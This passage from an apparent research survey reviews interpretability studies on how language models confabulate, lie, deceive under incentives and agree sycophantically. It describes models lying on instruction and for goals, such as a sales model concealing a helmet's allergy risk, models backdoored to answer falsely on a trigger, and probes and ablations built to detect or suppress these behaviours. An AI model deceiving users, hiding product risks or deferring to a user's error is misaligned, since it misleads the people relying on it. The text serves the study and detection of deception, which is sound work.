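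Recognition also seems not to depend on whether the stored fact is right. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B, in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the recognition features still worked on this wrong answer. One fact in one small model is weak evidence, but Cheang and colleagues tested a similar idea on thousands of questions.

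### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the same 12,293 queries about people's fathers, mothers, spouses or dates of birth. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly. To sort its 8,787 errors, the researchers ran each query again while blocking later tokens from attending to the person's name, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because the wrong answer had depended heavily on the name. They called the rest unassociated. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

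Naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace would be an associated error. He was born in Honolulu, but he built his career in Chicago, and the two names often occur together in text. Naming Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace would be an unassociated error.

Inside LLaMA, the associated errors resembled correct answers at all three steps of recall. The activations at the person's name were about as large, attention carried about as much information forward, and the activations at the last word varied just as much from person to person. In unassociated errors, the activations at the name were about 5% smaller in the middle layers, and attention carried less information forward. The activations at the last word were also much more alike across queries, apparently because they reflected the wording of the query more than the person.

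The researchers defined the groups by blocking attention, so their sorting rule partly guarantees the result about attention. They cite their interventions at the name and at the last word as independent support, but these are not fully independent either, because both positions lie on the same route. However, the rule did not require the activations for associated errors to overlap so closely with those for correct answers.

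This overlap defeated the usual ways of detecting false answers. For each kind of error, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROC scores for LLaMA were:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
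| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern. The popularity score is the average monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so the probes may have partly detected how famous the person was. Among the least popular people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of all LLaMA's errors but 29% of its errors about the most popular people, whom users are presumably more likely to ask about.

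Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to decline. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new queries of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It declined queries it had been answering correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on new ones only to 33%.

"Not knowing" therefore covers at least two computations. In the first, the subject contributes little, and the model writes something that fits the form of the question. In the second, the model recalls a wrong fact the same way it recalls a correct one. Only the first is clearly confabulation. In the second, the false association may itself be the stored answer, in which case the model is honestly mistaken and its statement follows B. The model could make this error even if a single honesty mechanism were working perfectly.

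The blocking rule cannot show that every associated error is an honest mistake. A model that answers "Chicago" might also have "Honolulu" stored but overridden by the stronger association, and Cheang and colleagues did not test for this. Their rule also cannot separate a strong false association from a case like Karpathy's, where the model uses related facts because the requested one is missing, since blocking the name would change the answer in both cases. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must depend on the name less than average, so some errors classed as unassociated probably depended on it as much as those answers did.

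### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

Confabulation also has an outward sign, which requires no access to the network. A model that is filling a gap may fill it differently each time, whereas one that is recalling a fact should repeat it. Semantic entropy, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, turned this into a measurement. The experimenter samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

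$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" belong to one group. If all ten answers name Sydney, $H$ is 0. If five name Sydney, three Melbourne and two Perth, it is about 1.03. The grouping matters because a model can word the same fact in many ways, and counting those as disagreements would make knowledge look like guessing. Ren and colleagues' repeated neutral questions are a simpler version of the idea.

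Cheang and colleagues tested a consistency measure of this type, with five sampled answers per query. On LLaMA, it separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. The results for Mistral were almost the same. One would expect this difference if a false association makes the model repeat the same wrong answer.

Varied answers are stronger evidence that a model has no stored answer than consistent answers are that it has one. A model with nothing stored about Australia's capital could still say "Sydney" every time because no other Australian city sounds as likely. A test using the neutral questions would then count "Sydney" as the model's belief, even though it was only a repeated guess. For yes-or-no propositions, Ren and colleagues add indirect questions, which help because a repeated guess may not agree with the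 model's answers about related details.

### A third reading besides true and false

Ignorance also complicates the falsity test. A model that has learned nothing bearing on a statement has no basis for treating it as true or false, but an ordinary probe has only those two labels to give. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third. If $K$ is what the model has learned and $\phi$ is a statement, then

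- $\phi$ is **true** for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a set threshold;
- $\phi$ is **false** for the model if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$, the support for its denial, reaches a threshold;
- $\phi$ is **neither** if both fall short.

Two-way probes in effect set $P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K)$. Weak support for a statement then counts as strong support for its denial, so ignorance does not show up in the results.

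Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names to create statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" or a claim that the made-up drug Alostat treats the made-up disease candigemia. They mixed these with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words, and tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only to separate true from false could abstain, but still often labelled the invented statements as true or false with confidence. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The one that transferred best to new topics used every token of a statement, while most probes use only the last.

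In the best probe, the directions for truth and falsity were also almost fully separate, rather than opposites on a single line. Their effective rank was 1.93, where a value close to 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean full separation. A low score for truth is therefore not a falsity signal. An experimenter who tested for falsity with a two-way probe could record F as on when the model had nothing stored, and so mistake a guess for a lie.

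The third signal less clearly represents ignorance. A probe could learn to respond to odd-looking names such as "Staakess", much as Gemma's unknown-name latent responds to "Joordan". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further checking as stand-ins for missing knowledge. A harder test would pair familiar names with facts the model lacks, such as a well-known researcher with a paper the model has no record of. Associated errors would probably still be classified as "true", because the model's own associations support them.

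We also do not know whether models use this signal. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models along the truth direction from their best probe, the probability of the correct ending changed more than that of a random ending of the same length, but they did not run this test on the "neither" direction. Most of the causal evidence that a network uses a sign of ignorance still comes from the work on recognising names.

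### Lacking an answer and deciding to guess

A model may have an internal signal that it lacks the answer and respond anyway. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that a small Gemma chat model answered rather than declined, and looked at its activations just before each answer began. One latent distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The signal was far from perfect, but the model answered even when the signal was strong.

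Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing what one knows, from control, which is acting on that assessment. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) apply this distinction to chat models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* They wrote 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Their score combines how often a model holds back, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. Scores across 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could extract information from a document that contained it. The models that held back most were not reliably the ones whose confidence best matched their accuracy. This suggests that monitoring and control may be separate abilities, but 14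 models are too few to settle the question.

Leading models differ just as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent firm's test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. The most knowledgeable model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly.

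The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 scored 46 and gave wrong answers to roughly 70% of the questions it did not get right, so it was right on about 68% of all questions and wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and its rate of wrong answers was 11% by the same measure, so it must have been right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 had more correct answers stored, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones.

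Higher accuracy does not by itself make a model guess less. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model on an earlier version of the test, but a hallucination rate of 88%. Google's two Gemini 4 models have far lower rates, although the comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Training has some influence on how often a model guesses, since tests that score a refusal the same as an error reward guessing.

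The hallucination rate counts associated errors as well as guesses, and a model may produce an associated error through the same steps as a fact it has learned. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. If strong false associations were common on these questions and as hard to detect as they were in LLaMA-3-8B, a model could hardly reach such a low rate without refusing many questions it could have answered. Either such associations are rare on this test, or Argon refuses very often, or it can detect them in some way that LLaMA-3-8B could not.

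## How a model states a falsehood it knows to be false

A lie takes more steps than an error, which can happen simply because recall failed. To answer the prompt "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", a model has to retrieve "Canberra", keep it out of the reply and choose a substitute that a listener might accept, such as "Sydney" rather than "banana".

Reliable lying is some evidence that the model retrieves the correct answer. A model that ignored its stored answers would get about half of yes-or-no questions right by chance, so if it is almost always wrong when told to lie, those answers must be affecting what it says. Huan and colleagues looked for the steps that produce a lie inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

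### One lie, layer by layer

Huan and colleagues mainly used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They applied it at every token of the prompt, including the few fixed markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's reply in a chat model. They call these markers "dummy tokens" because they have no content of their own, but the network still runs all its layers on them.

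Although the prompt had already told the model to lie, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with high confidence at the question mark. Two tokens later, among the markers, the leading predictions were "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with the probability spread much more evenly. At the last token before the reply, the prediction was "Melbourne". The project page by Huan and colleagues shows that "Canberra" appeared at several positions when the researchers asked for the truth instead. The model therefore forms an answer several times in advance whether it lies or tells the truth. The difference when it lies is that false candidates appear at the markers.

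To find out whether the markers mattered, the researchers switched off parts of the network there and had a second language model score how convincingly the first one lied. Switching off MLP blocks in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention showed the order of events:

- Around layer 10, the markers take in information about the subject, "Australia".
- Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the instruction to lie.
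- Around layer 13, the last token reads the combined result and begins the lie.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, had a similar structure in somewhat later layers.

The same ablations barely affected truthful answers, so Huan and colleagues concluded that the markers serve as a scratchpad specifically for lying. The comparison does not show that they are specific to lying, because a truthful model has its answer by the question mark and has nothing left to work out. An instruction to name some other Australian city would also require a second step, which the model might carry out at the same markers. Ruling this out requires controls that separate lying from merely giving a wrong answer.

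*Rift* (2026) provides further evidence that lying takes extra computation. The models in the study invented their own lies, and every lie had a higher "residual rank" than a true answer about the same fact. The paper interprets this measure as a sign of internal work. Telling the model to hide the lie raised the rank further, but that prompt was also longer, and length alone can raise the rank.

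### Switching the lie off

Huan and colleagues define the probabilities of hallucination and of lying almost identically:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth})$$

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

$P(\text{truth})$ is the total probability the model gives to correct answers, averaged over a set of questions. "Lying intent" means the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when simply asked for Australia's capital and 0.04 when told to lie. Its probability of hallucinating on that question is 0.05, and its probability of lying is 0.96.

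Both formulas count wrong answers regardless of how the model produced them, so a model with nothing stored about Australia would score high on both. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore used only questions on which the probability of hallucination was below 0.1 and the probability of lying was above 0.9.

They then found the attention head that reduced lying the most when switched off, then the head that reduced it the most in combination with the first, and so on. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads switched off, the probability of lying fell to about the level of hallucination, which is how often the model was wrong when asked plainly. In a longer example, the model was told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos and described him as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

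The correct answer must therefore have been available throughout the lie, since switching off heads is unlikely to have supplied it. The role of the 12 heads is less clear. They might suppress the correct answer or select the false one, but they might also only carry the instruction to lie from one part of the prompt to another. In that case, the ablation would have stopped the instruction from affecting the answer, and the model would have answered the question as usual.

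Steering gave a weaker version of the same effect. The researchers derived a lying direction from 200 pairs of prompts and pushed the activations the opposite way, which raised the share of honest answers to prompts that asked for lies from 20% to 60%. They also found that activations from hallucinations were generally closer to those from truths than activations from lies were. This fits the idea that lying is a separate computation, but some of the distance may reflect the prompts, because only the lies came from prompts that asked for falsehoods.

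### Lying on instruction and lying for a goal

Few users ask a chat model to lie to them. Lies that a model tells because they help with some other task are more worrying, and their frequency is hard to predict from how often the model lies when told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared agents that only had an incentive to deceive with agents told to do so. In one setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.4% of the time with only an incentive and 87.5% of the time when instructed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.1% and 85.9%. The uninstructed lies also used a narrower range of tactics, although the instructed agents had also been given a deceptive role and worked examples.

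A false statement made under an incentive may not be a lie told for that incentive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system trades and conceals the trade a quarter of the time, but not because of what the listener will believe. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which brings no benefit. If a model tends to produce only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the benefit affects what it says.

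This comparison leaves out a model that denies trading whether or not it has traded, a case that matters for indifference. Such a model would also produce only the profitable falsehood, and its denials would be true whenever it had not traded. Changing whether it had traded would not change its answer, so the flip test would put D at zero. Shkolnikov also separates whether a model pursues a deceptive goal from where that goal came from. In a simulation where the prompt casts the model as a trader under pressure, the prompt has supplied most of the motive.

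*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lies inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. In one instructed example, a delivery vehicle had needed remote help, and the prompt told the model to answer deceptively about whether the vehicle had finished the job alone. In one spontaneous example, a missing safeguard had injured a factory worker, and reporting it would bring heavy fines, but the prompt did not tell the model to deceive. A second language model judged whether the spontaneous replies were honest.

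The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were partly aligned over the tokens of the reply. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the values were only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous examples classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive cases. The best probe trained on instructed examples reached 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. When the task was to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, a probe trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous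 omissions.

Steering transferred both ways, but here the instructed directions were usually stronger. Luikham took the directions from the last token of the prompt and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for each type of deception:

| Prompt and aim of steering | Type | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive; reduce deception | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
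| | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Incentive to deceive; increase deception | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to deceive; reduce deception | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Told to be honest; increase deception | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham also analyzed the scenarios where it did separately. Steering with the instructed direction made 97% of those replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction. Random directions made 35% honest, which means many of these fabrications were unstable to begin with.

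The two directions at the end of the prompt were nearly unrelated, yet each controlled deception in both settings. One explanation is that instructed and spontaneous deception start differently and then use some of the same machinery during the reply. The probe results support this, since a probe at the end of the prompt scored only 53% at predicting which spontaneous cases would turn out deceptive, compared with 50% for guessing. An instruction determines whether the model will deceive before the reply begins, but when there is only an incentive, the outcome may still be open at that point.

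The salesperson experiment by Huan and colleagues also suggests that instructed and uninstructed lies share some computation. Their model had to sell products with serious drawbacks, such as a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users, but it was not told to lie. In one conversation, it first assured a customer with sensitive skin that only a tiny fraction of cyclists had experienced problems. When steered towards honesty, it disclosed the allergy risk in its first reply. The computations therefore overlap enough for one intervention to affect both kinds of lie, but all these results are also compatible with separate computations that lead to a shared last stage.

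### Different types of deception

If lying were a single computation, one probe might detect all of it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B with 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. For each type, they wrote one honest and one deceptive system prompt and trained a probe to tell which the model had received.

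Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the subject of the training statements explained 2.5%. On ten separate datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and picking the best of the 16 types for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the winning probes after seeing the results. But when they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choices were not just luck. On new examples they generated for each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the top three for only eight.

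The probes' scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, trick, false alarm and white lie were closely correlated. Those for overt lies, bluffing, concealment and partial truth formed a looser group, and counterfeit did not group with any other type. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the 16 types reflect a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent, and acknowledge that part of what the probes detect may be common to all 16 types.

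However, these probes probably don't measure a falsity signal. During training, the model's reply was the same whether the prompt told it to be honest or deceptive. The reply might begin "The blue whale is the", and its last five tokens were removed so that the probe could not use the truth of the statement. The probe therefore had to learn which instruction the model had been given. In the causal model, this is closer to A, the pressure on the model, than to F.

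This would explain why the standard probe did worse than guessing on one set of questions from the MASK benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.374. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told the truth about a software fault, but the probe flagged the reply as deceptive. The prompt had pressured the model to protect the company, and the probe may have responded to that pressure. Different types of deception may therefore involve different pressures without requiring the model to state falsehoods in a different way.

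### The sentence where a model commits

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can spread the steps of a lie over dozens of sentences. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, developed a way to find where deception becomes likely. They keep the first $k$ sentences of the reasoning, have the model continue from there 50 times, and record $p_k$, the share of continuations that end in deception. The effect of sentence $k$ is

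$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

If 20 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 after it, $\Delta_k$ is 0.4. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise above 0.3 a commitment juncture.

Four open models were tested in a card game with bluffing, a maze where the model guides an explorer, investment advice, used-car sales and negotiation over a job offer. Deception was useful in each, but the models were not prompted to deceive. The share of deceptive traces with a commitment juncture ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first juncture came between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning.

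People could often see the change too. Most groups of five readers found the outcome unclear when they saw a trace that stopped just before the juncture, and 26% predicted deception. When the trace included one more sentence, 79% predicted deception. But in three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no juncture, so the probability of deception must have risen gradually or been high from the start.

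Merrill and Srivastava also found small sets of attention heads, 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total, that affected the probability of the deceptive sentence. They chose the heads using only the card game. Patching activity from an honest continuation into these heads reduced the sentence's probability by 46% to 75% in that game and by 31% to 77% in the other settings. Patching the same number of random heads usually had less than half the effect. In one model, steering with the chosen heads for only the first 50 tokens reduced the deception rate from 63% to 52%.

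The transfer between settings suggests a reusable mechanism for committing to deception, but the maze labels don't separate deception from error. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide that misreads the map gets the same label as one that prolongs the journey to earn more. The results also don't show whether the same heads are involved in instructed lies, which share many heads with sycophancy according to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*.

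### Low belief with high commitment

A liar can defend a claim firmly while thinking it false. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate these two attitudes separately. With each answer, the model reported its belief, $b$, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct, and its commitment, $c$, meaning how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and the gap is

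$$\Gamma = c - b$$

When Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash gave deceptive answers as instructed, their average belief ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 and their average commitment from 0.21 to 0.52. On one dataset, an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.1.

Asad and colleagues call deception "emergent" when the prompt gave the model a reason to mislead but did not ask for a falsehood. For Qwen and GLM, the average gap was positive for deceptive answers in all eight comparisons and negative for other answers, though in GLM the gap was sometimes as small as 0.03. Low belief detected deception better than the gap did, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 for induced deception and 0.89 for emergent deception. The 0.99 figure pools answers from different prompts, so it partly measures how well the ratings identify the prompt.

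The models still gave their deceptive answers lower ratings when the researchers showed them their own answers in a new conversation with only the original question, so the low ratings were not merely a response to the instruction to be false. When the models had not been asked for a falsehood, average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

A model that recognises a falsehood afterwards may not have represented it as false while writing it. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for a related mistake, treating a later report as evidence of an earlier state. Asad and colleagues looked for the earlier state directly, using a probe trained on activations from when the models judged whether a response was deceptive. The probe worked well on those judgements, but when applied while the models were generating the responses, it did no better than random directions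 could explain. The test was not very sensitive, so F may still have been on during generation, but the low ratings alone cannot establish that.

### False answers that the model rates as true

Some models do not give low ratings to the falsehoods they state. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to include. The models' average belief in their false answers was 0.84 and 0.87 in two of these combinations, both triggered by a woman's name, and between 0.45 and 0.60 in the other four.

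Qwen2.5-72B was the clearest case. It answered 97% of questions correctly without the name and 6% with it, so it had the answers stored. But its belief ratings barely distinguished false answers from correct ones (AUROC 0.53).

These false answers may be learned reflexes, like those of the model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Training required only that the model answer wrongly whenever the trigger appeared, and the simplest thing to learn could be a switch that swaps "true" and "false". If the switch acts before the model settles on an answer, it changes B for that conversation, and the model honestly reports a false belief. If it acts afterwards, the model retrieves the right answer and automatically reverses it.

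The flip test would not distinguish the second kind of switch from a lie. On yes-or-no questions, reversing the stored answer gives a D of −1, the same as a perfect liar. A belief rating might not help either, because it is another judgement about truth made with the trigger still in view, so the switch could reverse it too. A lying model might also give a rating that supports its lie.

As with sycophancy, asking a related question with the trigger still in place would help to separate these cases. If a model denied that Canberra was the capital but still named it as the seat of parliament, the switch would probably affect only the yes-or-no reply.

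## What happens when a model agrees with a user's mistake

A user who writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" gives the model both a falsehood and a weak reason to believe it, whereas a model told to lie about the capital has to come up with a falsehood itself. If a model agrees with the user and answers "Sydney", there are three possible explanations.

On the missed-error account, the user's opinion biases the search for an answer, so the network reaches "Sydney" without comparing it with "Canberra". On the override account, the network retrieves "Canberra", represents the user's claim as false and outputs "Sydney" anyway. This is the only account that requires the falsity signal to be on. On the updating account, the network treats the user's opinion as evidence and adopts "Sydney" as its own answer to the question.

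### When agreeing is reasonable

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)}$$

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Since this is a common mistake, assume users would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A model that gave Sydney a probability of 5% should then raise it to about 14% and still answer "Canberra". A model that gave Sydney 40% should raise it to 67% and change its answer. The second model would be wrong, but it would not be lying, because it would have updated correctly from the little it knew. Updating is a failure when a model raises the probability of the user's claim more than the evidence justifies.

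In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate justified updating from sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. Each model also estimated how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. The researchers then calculated what each model should conclude based on its own estimates, so they didn't need to know the correct answer.

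They then added an opinion to the prompt. In one version a named stranger believed in the outcome, and in the other the user did. Anyone's opinion may be evidence, so the telling measure is the extra shift when the user replaces the stranger, in log odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{stranger}}}{1-p_{\text{stranger}}}$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, the stranger's opinion had almost no effect (−0.08), but attributing the opinion to the user added 0.62, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini, the stranger's opinion produced a shift of 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08, which would raise a 50% chance to 52%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift is therefore compatible with updating, while most of Llama's depended on the opinion being the user's. This comparison assumes that a user's opinion is no better evidence than a stranger's, which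 may be wrong when users know more about their own circumstances.

The user's opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's error by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model had overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it by 0.104 when the model had underreacted. Sycophancy can therefore make a model that underreacts to evidence look more rational by accident. However, this measure of error doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so even a justified response to the opinion can count as error.

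BASIL can show that a model shifted its stated probabilities too far, but not whether it internally represented the user's claim as false. Atwell and colleagues treat these probabilities as behaviour and do not claim that they match anything inside the network.

Shapira and colleagues make the strongest case for updating. They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes with the user and an outside source backing different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they more often sided with the source if the prompt presented it as trustworthy. Shapira and colleagues also found that models defer when no approval is at stake, using prompts that said only a private fact-checker would see the reply. This is evidence against a calculated bid for approval, but weaker evidence against a habit produced by training for approval, because a habit could operate regardless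 of who will see the reply.

They also tested whether deferring to users and accepting answers from reliable sources share a mechanism in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 of the billions of weights and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers instead chose weights using examples with reliable sources and no user opinion, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to share only part of their mechanism.

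By Bayes' rule, a firmly held answer should also be harder to overturn than a loosely held one, as in the example with 5% and 40%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They measured how firmly a model held an answer by how far the answer's probability exceeded that of the user's option.

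When the claim came with the question, even base models gave more weight to a professor than to someone with a record of mistakes. This looks like updating, and it was present before any training on human preferences. But base models seldom gave way to an objection after answering, and every post-trained model did so more often than its base model. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as tentative ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and updating does not explain it well.

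### The correct answer, layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point in the network where the user's opinion takes effect. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question. The sentence always named one of the three wrong options, picked at random.

Seven open models of similar size chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures overstate how often the models abandoned an answer they had, because they include questions the models could not answer unaided, and random guessing would match the user a quarter of the time.

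To follow the choice through the network, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, as Huan and colleagues did for instructed lies. At each layer they calculated a Decision Score for an option $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the option's raw score at that layer, $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the four options' raw scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the options score 5, 3, 1 and 1, their Decision Scores are nearly 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

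In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct option nor the user's had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two runs separated between layers 16 and 19. The model came to favour the user's option when the opinion was included and the correct option otherwise. With the opinion included, it did not strongly favour the correct option at any layer.

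Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their readout fits the missed-error account at least as well. If the model had first settled on the correct option and then rejected it, that option should have led for a few layers before falling behind. However, the readout can miss an answer because it detects answers only in a form ready for output, and only at the position where the answer will appear. In the instructed lie that Huan and colleagues traced, "Canberra" was visible at the question mark, several tokens before the reply.

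Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs. Inserting activations from the plain question into the run with the user's opinion cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement on plain questions to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, Llama's last, and a swap that late would change the output whichever of the three accounts is correct.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* located the effect of the opinion more precisely in the same Llama model. For comparison, the researchers removed the opinion from each question and swapped two option letters, so that the correct answer changed from, say, D to B. They then patched activations from the original question into each run, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt.

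When the letters were swapped, the patch restored the original answer only from layer 17 onwards, where the network retrieves its answer. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the patch began to work at around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token before retrieval began. A small group of early attention heads carried this information, and switching them off removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy on questions without an opinion.

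Largely the same heads mattered when the user described an answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so these heads do more than copy a word. The later heads that retrieve answers strongly encoded the correct option when the user gave no opinion, and the user's option when the user gave one. The opinion seems to change which answer the model retrieves, and the model needs no separate step to reject an answer it has already retrieved.

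A redirected search is compatible with both missed error and updating. The two should differ in whether the redirection depends on how reliable the opinion is, but the results conflict on this point. Wang and colleagues found that agreement changed by no more than 4.4% for any model when users described themselves as beginners or experts, and that Llama's late activations for the different levels of expertise largely overlapped. But Yao and colleagues found a clear ranking of sources in some of the same model families. One possible reason for the difference is that Yao and colleagues measured small shifts in probability as well as changed answers. Another is that their least credible sources admitted to being wrong almost every time, which is a stronger reason for distrust than being a beginner.

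### Whether sycophancy is one thing

All of this concerns agreement about facts, but "sycophancy" also covers flattery and agreement about opinions. If one mechanism produced all three, we could learn about the others by measuring any one of them.

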